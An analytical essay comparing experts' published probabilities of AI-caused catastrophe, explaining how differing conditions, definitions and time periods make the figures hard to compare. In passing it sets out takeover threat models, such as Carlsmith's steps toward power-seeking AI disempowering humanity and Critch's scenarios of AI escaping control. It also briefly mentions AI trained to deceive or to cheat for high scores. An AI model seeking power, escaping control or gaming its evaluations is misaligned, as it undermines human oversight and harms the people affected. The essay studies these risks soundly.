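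Grace's published figure rose from 7% in 2022 to 19% in 2023. The 19% comes from her talk *Will AI end everything?*, which she introduced as being about how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or the like". On her slides, she called the outcome "Losing the future". AI Impacts lists the 19% as the probability of a bad future under AI agents with bad goals. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* gives it as a probability of extinction, but says in a footnote that it includes some scenarios without extinction.

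The argument in the talk fits the broader descriptions. Grace started from a simple version: very smart AI will exist, it will have goals, and those goals will be bad. She then asked how much of the world's thinking would go towards bad futures and how much towards good ones. The answer depends on how much new thinking AI adds and how much of that thinking AI agents control. People could survive in a future that such agents steer, so extinction is only part of the 19%.

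Destroying the world is presumably a narrower outcome than losing the future. If so, Grace could have held both estimates in 2022, with the 7% included in the 19%. She may also have become more worried, but a higher number for a broader outcome doesn't establish that. The 19% was her most recent estimate in AI Impacts' list at the end of 2023.

### Two questions for the same people

Rob Bensinger's May 2021 survey shows how much the same people's answers on the same day depend on how the outcome is described. He sent it to about 117 people who researched long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the funder Open Philanthropy, or who had recently left OpenAI. He received 44 answers.

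Both questions asked "How likely do you think it is" that "the overall value of the future" would be "drastically less than it could have been, as a result of" a particular cause. The table gives the rest of each question verbatim.

| Cause | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research" | About 30% | 20% |
| "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended" | About 40% | 30% |

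Several respondents said they gave the second cause a higher number because researchers might work out how to align AI, but the people who build it might ignore them or apply the solution badly. But neither outcome includes every case of the other. One respondent gave the first cause the higher number because a huge research effort might also help to prevent disasters such as nuclear war.

Respondents also disagreed about what "drastically less" meant. One thought it could mean either the destruction of the world or a wonderful future that might have been far better, and gave an answer between the two. Another answered 50% to the second question but said it would be more like 15% on the most plausible narrow reading, so their number could change more than threefold without any change in what they expected to happen.

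Bensinger had deliberately left the threshold vague because he thought most AI catastrophes would be so extreme that it wouldn't matter. In the discussion afterwards, he said he would count the loss of a tenth of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe. Ord's definition requires the loss of most of it, so the two could give different probabilities even if they fully agreed about the future.

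Aird compared the results with the estimates in the database, but warned that most weren't directly comparable. The survey's figures were notably higher than those from Ord, Christiano, Shah, Fodor, the 2008 Oxford conference and several others. They were similar to Armstrong's or a little lower, and lower than Shlegeris's 50%. That made them roughly the fourth highest of about fifteen. Aird found this surprising because many of the earlier estimates came from people at the same organisations, so a survey of 44 of their colleagues should have given figures nearer the middle.

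Bensinger suggested that optimists had been more willing to publish their numbers, since giving a low probability makes a person sound more sober and less like a crank. If he was right, the published numbers were lower than what the field as a whole believed. Aird objected that earlier anonymous surveys had also produced low numbers, and thought this survey had probably attracted unusually worried people or encouraged high answers.

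Another survey from about the same time supports Aird's suspicion. In it, 75 researchers gave a mean of 23% and a median of 10% for the chance of any existential catastrophe due to AI, including misuse. This outcome was at least as broad as the one in Bensinger's second question, so the estimates should have been at least as high if the same people had answered in the same way. MIRI staff, whose median answer to Bensinger's second question was 70%, made up 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in his survey and only 1 of 43 in the other. The other survey was also multiple choice, with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have led people to give lower answers.

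Respondents to more recent surveys have also understood the same question differently. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit for AI safety leaders asked attendees for the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median of the 59 public answers was 25%. One respondent put extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not be bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it. The median therefore combines probabilities of different outcomes.

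## Are the numbers conditional or unconditional?

Two estimates of the same outcome can measure different things. A conditional estimate assumes that something else happens, such as somebody building AGI, while an unconditional estimate also accounts for the chance that it doesn't.

For any fixed period, a simple formula connects the two:

P(catastrophe) = P(AGI in the period) × P(catastrophe given AGI) + P(catastrophe from lesser AI)

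The last term covers disasters in which AGI never arrives during the period, such as a war started by a false alarm from a much weaker system. Ord did not need this term when he multiplied 50% by 20% to explain his 10%, because he was estimating the risk from AI more intelligent than humanity.

A person's unconditional number can rise because they think AGI is more likely to arrive, even if they think it is just as dangerous as before. Suppose someone has always believed that AGI has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. If they once gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving this century and now give it 95%, their unconditional number goes from 10% to 19%. The two kinds of number get closer together as AGI comes to seem certain, so confusing them causes the largest errors with old estimates.

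Aird put conditional and unconditional estimates on separate sheets of the 2020 database. AI Impacts put them in one table, where Ord appears twice for 2020, once at 10% and once at 20%. The last column marks each person's latest best guess, but anyone who copies only the name, year and percentage will lose that information.

### What speakers leave unsaid

Besides assuming that someone builds AGI, speakers often make unstated assumptions about how suddenly AI improves and how much work people do to make it safe.

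People in the field use "fast takeoff" for a sudden jump to far above human level and "slow takeoff" for steadier progress, which leaves time to correct mistakes. Rohin Shah prefers "gradual" to "slow", because progress without sudden jumps could still happen quickly.

An estimate may also be conditional on people doing no more safety work, about as much as expected, or as much as they can. People who warn about AI usually hope to prompt more of this work, so their estimate for a world that ignores the problem can be much higher than their overall estimate. In a comment under *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, Shah reported Ord's view that unconditional estimates are clearer, because it's usually unclear exactly what a condition covers.

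Unless safety work backfires, a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe without it should be at least as high as their overall estimate. So if their overall estimate today is higher than the one they once gave for a world without safety work, they have become more worried. A lower overall estimate today doesn't show that they changed their mind, because the two estimates could have differed that way from the start.

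### Rohin Shah's numbers

Shah has given numbers under several of these assumptions, so his record is easy to misread. The earliest come from AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, recorded in August 2019, when he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. Asya Bergal asked him how likely things were to go well by default, without further safety research "by us". Shah answered 80 to 90%, then settled on 90%, though he said that felt far too confident.

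That leaves a 10% chance of disaster. Shah explained that he was supposing the AI safety field vanished, but its past work and every other conscientious AI researcher remained. Those researchers would notice failures and correct them. AI Impacts describes the missing people as "current longtermists", people who give great weight to the far future, some of whom work on AI safety for that reason. The 10% covered only AI systems that work against humans, and Shah gave it before adjusting for other researchers' views.

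In the same conversation he said his optimism depended most on gradual progress. If AI jumped from below human level to vastly superhuman in a week, he would put the chance of doom at "70% or something, maybe more". He trusted this figure even less than his others, because he couldn't picture such a world.

Shah's 5% often appears beside these figures, but it dates from the spring of 2020. He worked it out in the comments under *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, after a reader brought up *The Precipice* and he converted his and Ord's numbers to compare them. His own 10% assumed no action by longtermists, whereas Ord's 20% assumed that AGI arrives this century. If longtermists could halve the risk, Shah's overall figure would be 5%. It would be very slightly higher if AGI arrived this century, because people would have less time to prepare. This made him about four times as optimistic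 as Ord, which he thought was a small difference given how uncertain they both were. Comparing Shah's 10% directly with Ord's 20% would have shown only a twofold difference, and comparing it with Ord's 10% would have shown none.

Shah called the 5% "very made up", even more so than the 10%. When Aird asked how much a surprisingly large effort would help, Shah guessed it might lower the risk to 1 in 25 or 1 in 30, since extra work would have diminishing returns.

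Later in the discussion he realised that he was pessimistic about sudden jumps, and he raised both figures to account for them. His figure without longtermists rose by about five percentage points to about 15%, and his overall figure rose by about four to about 9%. Aird had noted both revisions in the database by 20 May 2020.

If Shah's original 10% applied only to gradual progress and his 70% applied to a sudden jump, his revised combined figure of 15% implies about an 8% chance of a jump. He also seems to have expected longtermists to achieve less if there was a jump. He thought their work would halve the original 10%, but would remove only one of the five percentage points he had added for sudden jumps.

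Shah gave another set of numbers in a November 2021 podcast interview, Future of Life Institute's *Rohin Shah on the State of AGI Safety Research in 2021* (2021). He repeated his "cached" answers of 5% overall and 10% without longtermists for the chance of extinction because AI systems pursue aims their designers didn't intend. His answer was "maybe 33%, maybe 70%" for a world in which nobody at all tries to deal with the problem. In that world, companies train a language model on human feedback in the most obvious way and release it, even if it is plainly causing harm during training.

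| Date | Figure | What Shah assumed |
|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | 10% | No further work by longtermists |
| August 2019 | 70% or more | A sudden jump to far above human level |
| Spring 2020 | 5% | Nothing |
| Spring 2020, revised | 15% | No further work by longtermists |
| Spring 2020, revised | 9% | Nothing |
| November 2021 | 5% | Nothing |
| November 2021 | 10% | No further work by longtermists |
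| November 2021 | 33–70% | Nobody at all addresses the problem |

Shah gave both the 5% and the 70% in a single answer in 2021. Comparing only the 5% from 2020 with the 70% from 2021 would wrongly suggest that his estimate had risen fourteenfold in about a year and a half. By Bayes' rule, a rise that large would require him to have learned something 44 times as likely if catastrophe was coming as if it wasn't.

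Shah's 10% from 2019 and 33–70% from 2021 have different conditions, though both seem to describe a world without safety work. AI Impacts words the conditions as "without additional intervention by long-termist community" and "if literally no one tries to address problems". In the 2019 case, most of the world's AI researchers are still fixing what goes wrong. The large gap between the two figures shows how much Shah relied on those researchers, and isn't evidence that his views changed. He also gave 70% in both years, but this doesn't show that his views were stable, because the 2019 figure was for a sudden jump and the 2021 figure was for universal neglect.

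When Shah gave 5% in 2021, he was probably repeating a number he remembered, not lowering a settled estimate of 9% from 2020. He said in the podcast that he would probably come up with something different if he sat down to work it out, but was "way too anchored" on his earlier estimates to do so. For the same reason, the repeated 5% and 10% are weak evidence that his view had stayed the same.

### Shah since 2021

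By June 2023, when Shah led an alignment team at DeepMind, he had become less willing to give a single figure. In 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, the host asked him how likely AI was to leave humanity worse off. Shah set aside misuse and wider social disruption, on which he said his opinions varied wildly from day to day. For misalignment alone, he said anything above 1% and below 50% seemed justifiable. He again attributed his more consistent past answers to anchoring. The range includes his earlier figures of 5%, 9% and 10%, so it doesn't show a change in either direction, but its width does show how little he thought anyone could know.

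He also told 80,000 Hours that getting models to behave well had become the main obstacle to turning them into useful products. This makes his 2019 assumption of "no further work by longtermists" harder to apply. Companies now have commercial reasons to do some alignment work even without longtermists, so the assumption excludes a different share of the total effort than it did then.

Shah's most recent interview with 80,000 Hours came out in June 2026, some time after he recorded it. By then he was head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind. When asked why he thought the chances were so good, he gave reasons but no percentage. He said that AI would probably not take over the world, but that a takeover was plausible enough to justify a lot of work. "Probably not" implies only that the risk is below 50%, which is consistent with every overall figure he has given.

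Shah said he had seen no compelling argument that catastrophic misalignment happens by default. He agreed that companies could easily train AI to deceive them by accident, but said they would train on tasks lasting a week or a month at most. He thought the natural result would be a system that cheats to score well over that time, not one with an ambition large enough to require taking over the world. He also expected people to see many of the problems in advance.

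He is now optimistic about the methods his own team works on, which gives him a stake in that view, but he was already optimistic as a student in 2019. The good behaviour of current models hasn't changed his views much, because his original worry was about systems too capable for people to oversee, and those don't exist yet.

He told 80,000 Hours that AI had by now developed smoothly enough to make a sudden jump to a model with unexpectedly great abilities "pretty unlikely". That would be a reason to take back some of the points he added in 2020. But he still thought AI might speed up its own development so much that progress became very fast in calendar time, as he had feared in 2019, while staying smooth relative to the computing power and labour that went into it.

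### Gleave's three levels of effort

AI Impacts interviewed Adam Gleave, another doctoral student at Berkeley, three weeks after Shah. Gleave gave separate ranges for different amounts of safety work.

| Safety effort | Chance that AI causes "a significant risk of harm" |
|---|---|
| None | 60–70% |
| Median | 30–40% |
| Best case | 10–20% |

Gleave's other estimates in the interview help explain these ranges. He gave about a 10% chance that AI safety is as hard as MIRI suggests, in which case there is "probably nothing we can do". That would account for much of the risk that remains even with the best effort. He also gave a 20–30% chance that developers will solve the problem by default unless they are completely careless. In the remaining 60–70%, safety work could make the difference.

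Gleave thought a median effort would roughly halve the risk, much as Shah thought longtermists would. Gleave's numbers are several times higher than Shah's, but it is hard to tell whether he was more pessimistic. Aird left Gleave's ranges out of the database for this reason. The question was whether advanced AI "poses a significant risk of harm", and Aird couldn't tell whether Gleave was giving the chance of harm or the chance that a risk exists. It was also unclear how much harm Gleave had in mind. Someone could be 65% sure that AI poses a significant risk and still think catastrophe unlikely, just as a doctor can be sure an operation is risky and still expect the patient to survive.

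Gleave gave both the 60–70% and the 10–20% in the same interview, so a reader who found them in separate articles could wrongly think he had become far more hopeful. AI Impacts treats the 30–40% as his best guess, and in December 2023 still listed it as his most recent.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith, whose six-step method Soares used to reach 77%, isn't one of the fourteen early writers, and he published his first estimate in 2021, after the baseline period. He is included because he wrote down all his assumptions and revised his answer to the same question a year later.

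Carlsmith estimated the chance that, by 2070, AI would cause an existential catastrophe by seeking power that people didn't want it to have. He considered systems that have advanced abilities, can make plans, and understand their situation well enough to act strategically. The table paraphrases his six steps as AI Impacts lists them and adds the running product of their probabilities. Each step's probability is conditional on the earlier steps.

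| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power harmfully, doing over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
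| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's 5% is unconditional, because it accounts for the chance that such systems won't be feasible. Dividing it by the 65% in the first row gives his probability if they become feasible, about 8%. Someone could quote either number as his estimate. The 8% isn't quite comparable with Ord's 20%, because Ord's number is conditional on someone actually building the systems.

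In 2022 Carlsmith at least doubled his estimate, to more than 10%. Both figures are unconditional and cover the same outcome by the same date, so this is a real increase.

Expecting powerful AI sooner can't explain all of the increase. If Carlsmith had become certain that the systems would be feasible and changed nothing else, his answer would have risen only to 7.9%. If he had also become certain that people would have strong incentives to build them, it would have reached 9.9%, just short of his new figure. Provided he kept the same six steps, he must have become more pessimistic about how hard it is to build safe systems or about what happens when people fail. At the end of 2023, more than 10% was still his most recent estimate in AI Impacts' list.

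### Does multiplying steps make the answer too low?

Soares has argued that Carlsmith's method is biased, and there are good reasons to suspect that it can produce answers that are too low. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, and a little caution at every step adds up. Someone who gives each of six steps a 90% probability ends up with 53%, or 35% with ten steps. People also find it hard to judge a step as if all the earlier ones had happened. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, people would probably have misjudged the danger badly, and the next step should look more likely than it does today. A list of steps may also leave out other routes to the same disaster.

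The bias can work in the opposite direction if someone lists the steps needed for survival. If they list six steps and, with the same caution, give each a 90% chance, they get a 53% chance of survival and a 47% chance of catastrophe.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere suggests that the answers may instead be low because catastrophe really does require several things to go wrong. For example, AI would have to cause a great disaster, and that disaster would then have to kill everyone. Sempere thinks forecasters should give some weight both to this explanation and to the possibility that the method is biased. He felt social pressure in his circle to treat Soares's objection as settling the matter.

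The method doesn't always produce a low number. According to AI Impacts, the forecaster Eli Lifland also used Carlsmith's model and reached 35% for a takeover by misaligned AI this century. The three estimates range from 5% to 77%, and most of that difference must come from the forecasters' beliefs about the individual steps.

Sempere was writing to explain why he distrusts very high estimates, but he still puts the chance of doom at about 10%, twice Carlsmith's original figure. He does so even though he gives only a 40% chance that such systems will be feasible by 2070. If his 10% covers the same period and the same systems, he gives catastrophe about a 25% chance once they are feasible, three times Carlsmith's 8% in 2021, so the two disagree more about this conditional risk than a comparison of their totals would suggest.

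Nuño Sempere also points out that any such calculation is itself conditional, because it assumes the model is roughly right. He suggests asking how likely that is, and what the risk would be if the model is wrong. If a forecaster is 70% confident in the six-step model and would put the risk at 20% if it is wrong, Carlsmith's 5% becomes about 10%, and Soares's 77% becomes about 60%.

Some forecasters add up scenarios instead of multiplying steps. Peter Wildeford listed thirteen ways the century might go, and the five that AI Impacts counts as AI catastrophes add up to about 25%. He gave a 22% chance that nobody develops very capable AI this century, so his probability of catastrophe if somebody does is about 32%. Adding up scenarios may make the answer too high rather than too low, because of the unpacking bias that Sandberg and Bostrom warned about in 2008.

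A constant bias would lower both of Carlsmith's numbers, so it would affect the change between them less than the level of his estimate. But AI Impacts gives no new probabilities for his six steps alongside the 2022 figure. If he reached that figure by overall judgement instead of multiplying the steps again, part of the increase could come from correcting the method rather than from a greater fear of AI.

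## Do the numbers cover the same period?

Carlsmith's estimates run to 2070 and Ord's to 2120, so Ord's cover fifty more years in which a catastrophe could happen. Other early writers chose different periods or didn't specify one.

| Kind of period | Example | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Carlsmith, 2021: existential catastrophe by 2070 | 2070, however often he repeats it |
| Rolling period | Ord, 2020: existential catastrophe in the next hundred years | 2120, or 2126 if he said the same today |
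| Years after powerful AI | Christiano, 2023: most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | Ten years after a date nobody knows |
| None | Shlegeris, 2020: existential catastrophe caused by AI | Never |

An estimate with a fixed end date covers a shorter period the later it is made. Guests at the Oxford conference in 2008 estimated the risk over the 92 years until 2100, and someone answering the same question now estimates it over 74.

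The period attached to a number can also change when someone else repeats it. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans was ">10% within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted him correctly but a few sentences later called it a greater than 10% chance by 2030, which cut the period from ten years to about four. If the risk is the same every year, 10% in four years is equivalent to 23% in ten, so the second version implies more than twice the risk over a decade.

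Some statements mention a time frame that isn't a deadline for the catastrophe. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026), a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gave about a 50% chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. He added that people's actions over the next two to ten years would determine the outcome. He didn't say when the deaths would happen, so it would be wrong to quote him as giving a 50% chance of extinction within ten years.

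### The usual conversion

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability *p* for a period of *H* years, and a reader wants the equivalent for *T* years. The usual method assumes that the risk is the same every year. Humanity's chance of surviving *H* years is 1 − *p*, so its chance of surviving any one year is (1 − *p*)^(1/*H*). The probability of catastrophe over *T* years is then:

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*T*/*H*)

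Leslie's 30% over 500 years is equivalent to a constant risk of about 6.9% per century, because the chance of surviving each century would be 0.7^(1/5), or about 93.1%. Dividing 30% by five gives 6%, which is slightly too low because five centuries at 6% each give a total risk of only 27%. In October 2021, Wikipedia's article *Global catastrophic risk* gave Leslie's figure as around 9% per century, which would come to 38% over five centuries.

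Aird's spreadsheet has columns that convert estimates to annual and per-century risks. Leslie's estimate becomes 0.07% a year and 6.89% a century, and the Oxford survey's 19% over 92 years becomes 20.47% a century. Aird's mean of the converted estimates of total risk is about 18% a century. Bostrom's 25% has no period, so its cells show an error message. Aird left the columns blank for the estimates about AI.

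### Why it fails for AI

The conversion works for asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, which are about as likely in one century as in the next. But the risk from superintelligence isn't constant, because a superintelligence can't kill anyone until someone builds it. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), many AI leaders and researchers think catastrophe becomes more likely once AGI arrives.

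Imagine a forecaster in 2026 who is sure that AGI will arrive in the 2040s. They give it a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe before 2050, and think that if humanity gets through that decade, it will be safe from AI. The table compares their beliefs with what a reader would calculate from just one of their numbers.

| Period | What the forecaster believes | Converted from their figure for the century | Converted from their figure for the 2040s |
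|---|---|---|---|
| 2030s | 0% | 2.2% | 20% |
| 2040s | 20% | 2.2% | 20% |
| Next hundred years | 20% | 20% | 89% |

The formula converts the forecaster's 20% risk for the century into about 2% for the 2040s, a ninth of what they believe, and converts their 20% for the 2040s into about 89% for the century. The forecaster's estimate for "the next ten years" would also rise from 0% in 2026 to 20% in 2040 without any change in their views.

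The error is smaller for someone who has little idea when AGI will arrive, because their risk is spread over many decades. But the formula is still wrong over long periods, because its result approaches 100%, while the estimate of someone who gives AGI a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe and expects safety afterwards never rises above 20%. The formula would work better if each new generation of AI brought a new danger of about the same size.

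### Dating AGI first

A better method, which Ord used to reach his 10%, is to estimate the chance that AGI arrives within the period and multiply it by the chance of catastrophe if it does. This assumes that any catastrophe follows soon after AGI. The table applies the method to an imaginary forecaster who comes to expect AGI sooner but always gives it a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe.

| Period | Chance of AGI, old and new | Chance of catastrophe, old and new |
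|---|---|---|
| Next ten years | 5%, then 50% | 1%, then 10% |
| This century | 50%, then 95% | 10%, then 19% |
| No limit | Nearly 100% both times | About 20% both times |

The forecaster's figure for the century almost doubles and their ten-year figure rises tenfold, while their figure with no time limit stays the same. An estimate for a short period therefore depends heavily on when its author expects AGI.

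An earlier arrival may also be more dangerous, because researchers have less time to prepare. Suppose someone gives AGI a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe if it arrives before 2040, and 10% if it arrives later. If they think the two cases are equally likely, their total is 20%. If they become 90% sure that it will arrive before 2040, the total rises to 28%, even though it has no deadline and their estimate for each case hasn't changed.

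### How the early writers' AGI dates have moved

Shane Legg's date for human-level machine intelligence has hardly changed since 2011. That year he told Kruel it had a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no global catastrophe halted progress. On 31 December 2011 he wrote that he was again leaving his forecast unchanged, and gave 2028 as the mean and 2025 as the most likely year.

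*Shane Legg's Vision* (Losey, 2023) reports that Legg repeated the 50% chance by 2028 in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He gave the same figure when 2028 was roughly two years away, in an interview covered in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*.

Keeping the same date for that long implies some change of view. Legg had given AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, and it didn't arrive. If he had learned nothing else, his chance for 2028 should have fallen from 50% to about 44%, because 40 of the remaining 90 percentage points lay between those two years. By staying at 50%, he was treating the progress he saw as slightly faster than he had expected.

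Legg may also have changed what he was forecasting. As The Decoder explains it, minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. Legg distinguishes this from full AGI, which can do everything human minds can, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies, and which he expected three to six years after minimal AGI. In 2011 he called "human level" a rather vague term. If he meant minimal AGI then, his date has barely moved, but if he meant full AGI, it has slipped from 2028 to the early 2030s.

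Other early writers' dates have come much closer. In *"Taking AI Risk Seriously"* (Arnold, 2018), the LessWrong writer Raymond Arnold said that in 2016 he had thought AGI was 25 to 100 years away. Two years later he found ten years plausible, twenty "quite possible" and thirty "quite likely". One reason was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go. But he admitted that a "somewhat embarrassing chunk" of his estimate came from what smart people he respected seemed to think, and that those people might be copying one another.

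Ord's median date for transformative AI is now 2038, but the top of his 80% confidence interval is more than a hundred years away. If the interval leaves a 10% chance on either side, he gives such AI at most a 90% chance of arriving within a century. His shorter timelines could therefore have raised his 10% risk estimate to nearly 18% without any change in how dangerous he thinks AI is.

### Andrew Critch's record

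Much of Arnold's 2018 post paraphrases conversations with Andrew Critch, who was then helping to run the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Speaking as Critch, Arnold wrote that "we may only have 10 years left", as a reason to spend money on saving time. In the same paraphrase, Critch expects "serious changes of some sort over the next 10 years", so the earlier remark is more likely about how soon AI would transform the world than about when everyone would die. The wording is Arnold's, and it includes no probability.

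The earliest figures for Critch in AI Impacts' list come from *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (Critch, 2023). It put humanity's chance of surviving the next 50 years at "somewhere around 20%", and at under 10% without a major international effort to control how AI is used. AI Impacts lists these as probabilities of about 80% and over 90% that humanity won't survive. The 80% covers extinction from any cause, although Critch thought AI would probably be a crucial part of it.

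The two figures are compatible only if Critch thought regulation could make a large difference. Even if he thought a major international effort would guarantee survival, he must have given it at least an 11% chance of happening. If he gave it a 20% chance, he must have thought humanity would have at least a 60% chance of surviving if the effort happened.

Critch expected AGI within ten years, but thought it probably wouldn't kill everyone immediately. He gave a 15–25% chance of extinction from a single AI system that escapes control and dominates the world. He had had 10–15% in mind until he saw how Microsoft was releasing its AI models. He gave about 50% to a slower process that could happen even if every AI system obeyed its users. Competition between those systems would gradually remove the world economy from human control, until some mixture of pollution, exhausted resources and war killed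 everyone.

In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024), Critch gave an 85% chance that humanity would not survive the development of AI, and this time he included dates.

| Route to extinction | 2023 | 2024 | When most of the 2024 risk falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI escapes control | 15–25% | 35% | 28 percentage points before 2030, with everyone dead before 2040 |
| People gradually give up the economy | About 50% | 50% | 40 percentage points in 2030–2040, with the last deaths in 2040–2050 |
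| Total | About 80% within 50 years, from any cause | 85% | |

Critch's date ranges, before 2030 and 2030–2040, are for when extinction becomes unavoidable. The deaths would come later, so it would be wrong to quote the 28% as his probability of extinction by 2030.

One reader doubted that the two routes were separate, since AI able to run an economy without people could probably kill them more quickly by other means. Critch replied in the comments on *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* that the 35% included any extinction that began with a loss of control. The 50% covers only futures without such a loss, so the two can be added. Those futures have a total probability of 65%, which means Critch gives humanity a 77% chance (50/65) of dying out by the slower route if it doesn't lose control of the first AGI systems.

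He also told commenters that the 85% was the chance that everyone would be dead by 2050. That claim is a little stronger than the post, which gives dates for only 68 of the 85 percentage points. If people gave up control of the economy after 2040, some of them might well live past 2050.

Critch's figures show how assuming a constant annual risk can fail. He put the risk of AI escaping control by 2050 at 35%, with 28 percentage points of that before 2030. A constant annual risk over those 25 years would put only about 8 points before 2030. Estimating when AGI will arrive first works much better, because he gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before the end of 2029, and 80% of 35% is 28%. Assuming a constant annual risk is even less accurate over longer periods. It turns an 85% risk over 25 years into 99.95% over a century, which would leave humanity about a 1 in 2,000 chance of survival, whereas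 Critch gave it a 15% chance of getting through the development of AI.

The same formula would exaggerate how much his view changed. It converts his 2023 estimate of 80% over 50 years into 55% over 25 years, so his estimate would seem to have risen from 55% to 85% in about a year. But in 2023 he already expected AGI by 2033 and the worst of the danger some years after that, so much of the 80% probably applied to the years before 2050.

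Comparing the outcomes directly is safer. Extinction from any cause by 2073 includes extinction from AI by 2050, and Critch gave the AI outcome a higher probability in 2024 than he had given the broader outcome in 2023. If we take both figures at face value, his estimate for the broader outcome rose by at least five percentage points. But he described both figures as approximate, and a five-point difference could be rounding.

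The rise from 15–25% to 35% for AI escaping control is better evidence that he had become more worried. A shorter AGI timeline can't explain much of the rise, because he already expected AGI within ten years and neither figure had a deadline. His estimate for the slower route didn't change.

Critch wrote that he didn't expect debate to change his AGI forecast, which he based on his own study of AI and more than a decade of private forecasting practice. He doesn't seem to have published a new probability since 2024. Public lists still give his p(doom) as 85% but leave out the 2050 date.

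## Were informal statements reported faithfully?

Shane Legg's and Paul Christiano's remarks lost more in the reporting than Critch's, which lost the 2050 date. Each man gave an interviewer a long, hesitant answer, which Wikipedia's list of p(doom) values reduces to "c. 5–50%" for Legg and "50%" for Christiano.

### Legg's "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%"

In 2011 Legg answered the questions that Alexander Kruel was emailing to AI researchers. In one, Kruel asked for the probability of "negative/extremely negative consequences as a result of badly done AI". He explained in a note that "negative" meant human extinction and "extremely negative" meant human suffering.

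Legg replied that the answer depended a lot on definitions. He thought humans would probably die out eventually and that technology would likely play a part, but extinction within a year of something like human-level AI was very different from extinction within a million years. For extinction within a year, he wrote, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

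Legg was saying how little he knew when he gave the figures 5% and 50%, and a reader needs both to see that. Quoted alone, the 5% makes him sound about as hopeful as Rohin Shah, and the 50% makes him sound like Buck Shlegeris in 2020. The two figures correspond to odds of 1 to 19 and 1 to 1, a nineteenfold difference. Legg didn't commit himself to either, and he didn't offer them as the ends of a calculated range, so the midpoint of 27.5% isn't his estimate.

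People who quote the numbers also leave out the one-year limit. Legg told Kruel that the people who understood a human-level system would probably scale it up at first. The machine might then improve itself, which could happen very fast or turn out to be impossible. If this process took three years to cause extinction, that outcome would fall outside his estimate, so he may have thought the total risk was higher. But Kruel had asked about badly done AI, and if Legg assumed this too, his estimate of the overall risk could have been lower, because developers might do it well.

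Kruel also asked how AI compared with other dangers. Legg called it his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen close behind, and gave no percentage for either.

Wikipedia dates Legg's entry 23 May 2025, the day an editor looked up the 2011 interview. The wrong date makes a remark from before deep learning dominated the field look like a response to ChatGPT. Legg doesn't seem to have published a newer probability of catastrophe. His later forecasts that people quote are about when AGI will arrive.

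### Christiano's 50%

Christiano's figure comes from an April 2023 interview on Bankless, a podcast mainly about cryptocurrency. The episode page, Bankless' *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano* (2023), lists a roughly two-minute segment called "Percentage Likelihood of Death by AI". Hoffman's newsletter promoting the episode, *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano*, gives the question as "What are our chances of the AI alignment doom scenario playing out?" According to TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity*, the hosts brought up an "Eliezer Yudkowsky doom scenario". As a guest a couple of months earlier, Yudkowsky had told them it was almost certainly too late to solve alignment.

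Christiano's answer covered more than Yudkowsky's scenario. He said Yudkowsky expected an extremely fast transformation once people develop AI, and described his own view as a little less extreme. He imagined something like a year between AI that is "a pretty big deal" and accelerating change, followed by further acceleration. On that view, he said, many things may feel like AI problems because they happen so soon after people build AI.

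Bove (2023), in *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*, quotes both probabilities he gave. One was "maybe" a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead. The other, which he introduced with "overall", was "up to a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level.

The 50% was therefore his figure for everything that might go wrong in a short period of very fast change, including disasters in which AI never takes control. His clarifying post, published on 27 April, five days after the date on the episode page, supports this reading. In it, he put the chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future at 46%, close to the earlier 50%, but the chance of AI takeover at only 22%.

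Christiano gave both numbers in the same interview, but news coverage separated them. The Independent's *ChatGPT creator says there’s 50% chance AI ends in ‘doom’* left out the 10–20% and described the 50% as the chance that the technology would destroy humanity. Hoffman's newsletter gave the 10–20% and left out the 50%.

Wikipedia cites the Independent article and uses its date, 3 May 2023. Christiano published his clarification six days earlier, so a reader who sorts his statements by date will think the 50% replaced the 46%. A footnote gives the fuller breakdown, but it describes his 20% as a chance of human extinction, when he had said "most humans".

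PauseAI, which campaigns for governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI, keeps a similar list. In an earlier version, PauseAI attached a note to Christiano's entry: "Cumulative risks go to 50% when you get to human-level AI". The current version, *List of p(doom) values*, has no note on his entry.

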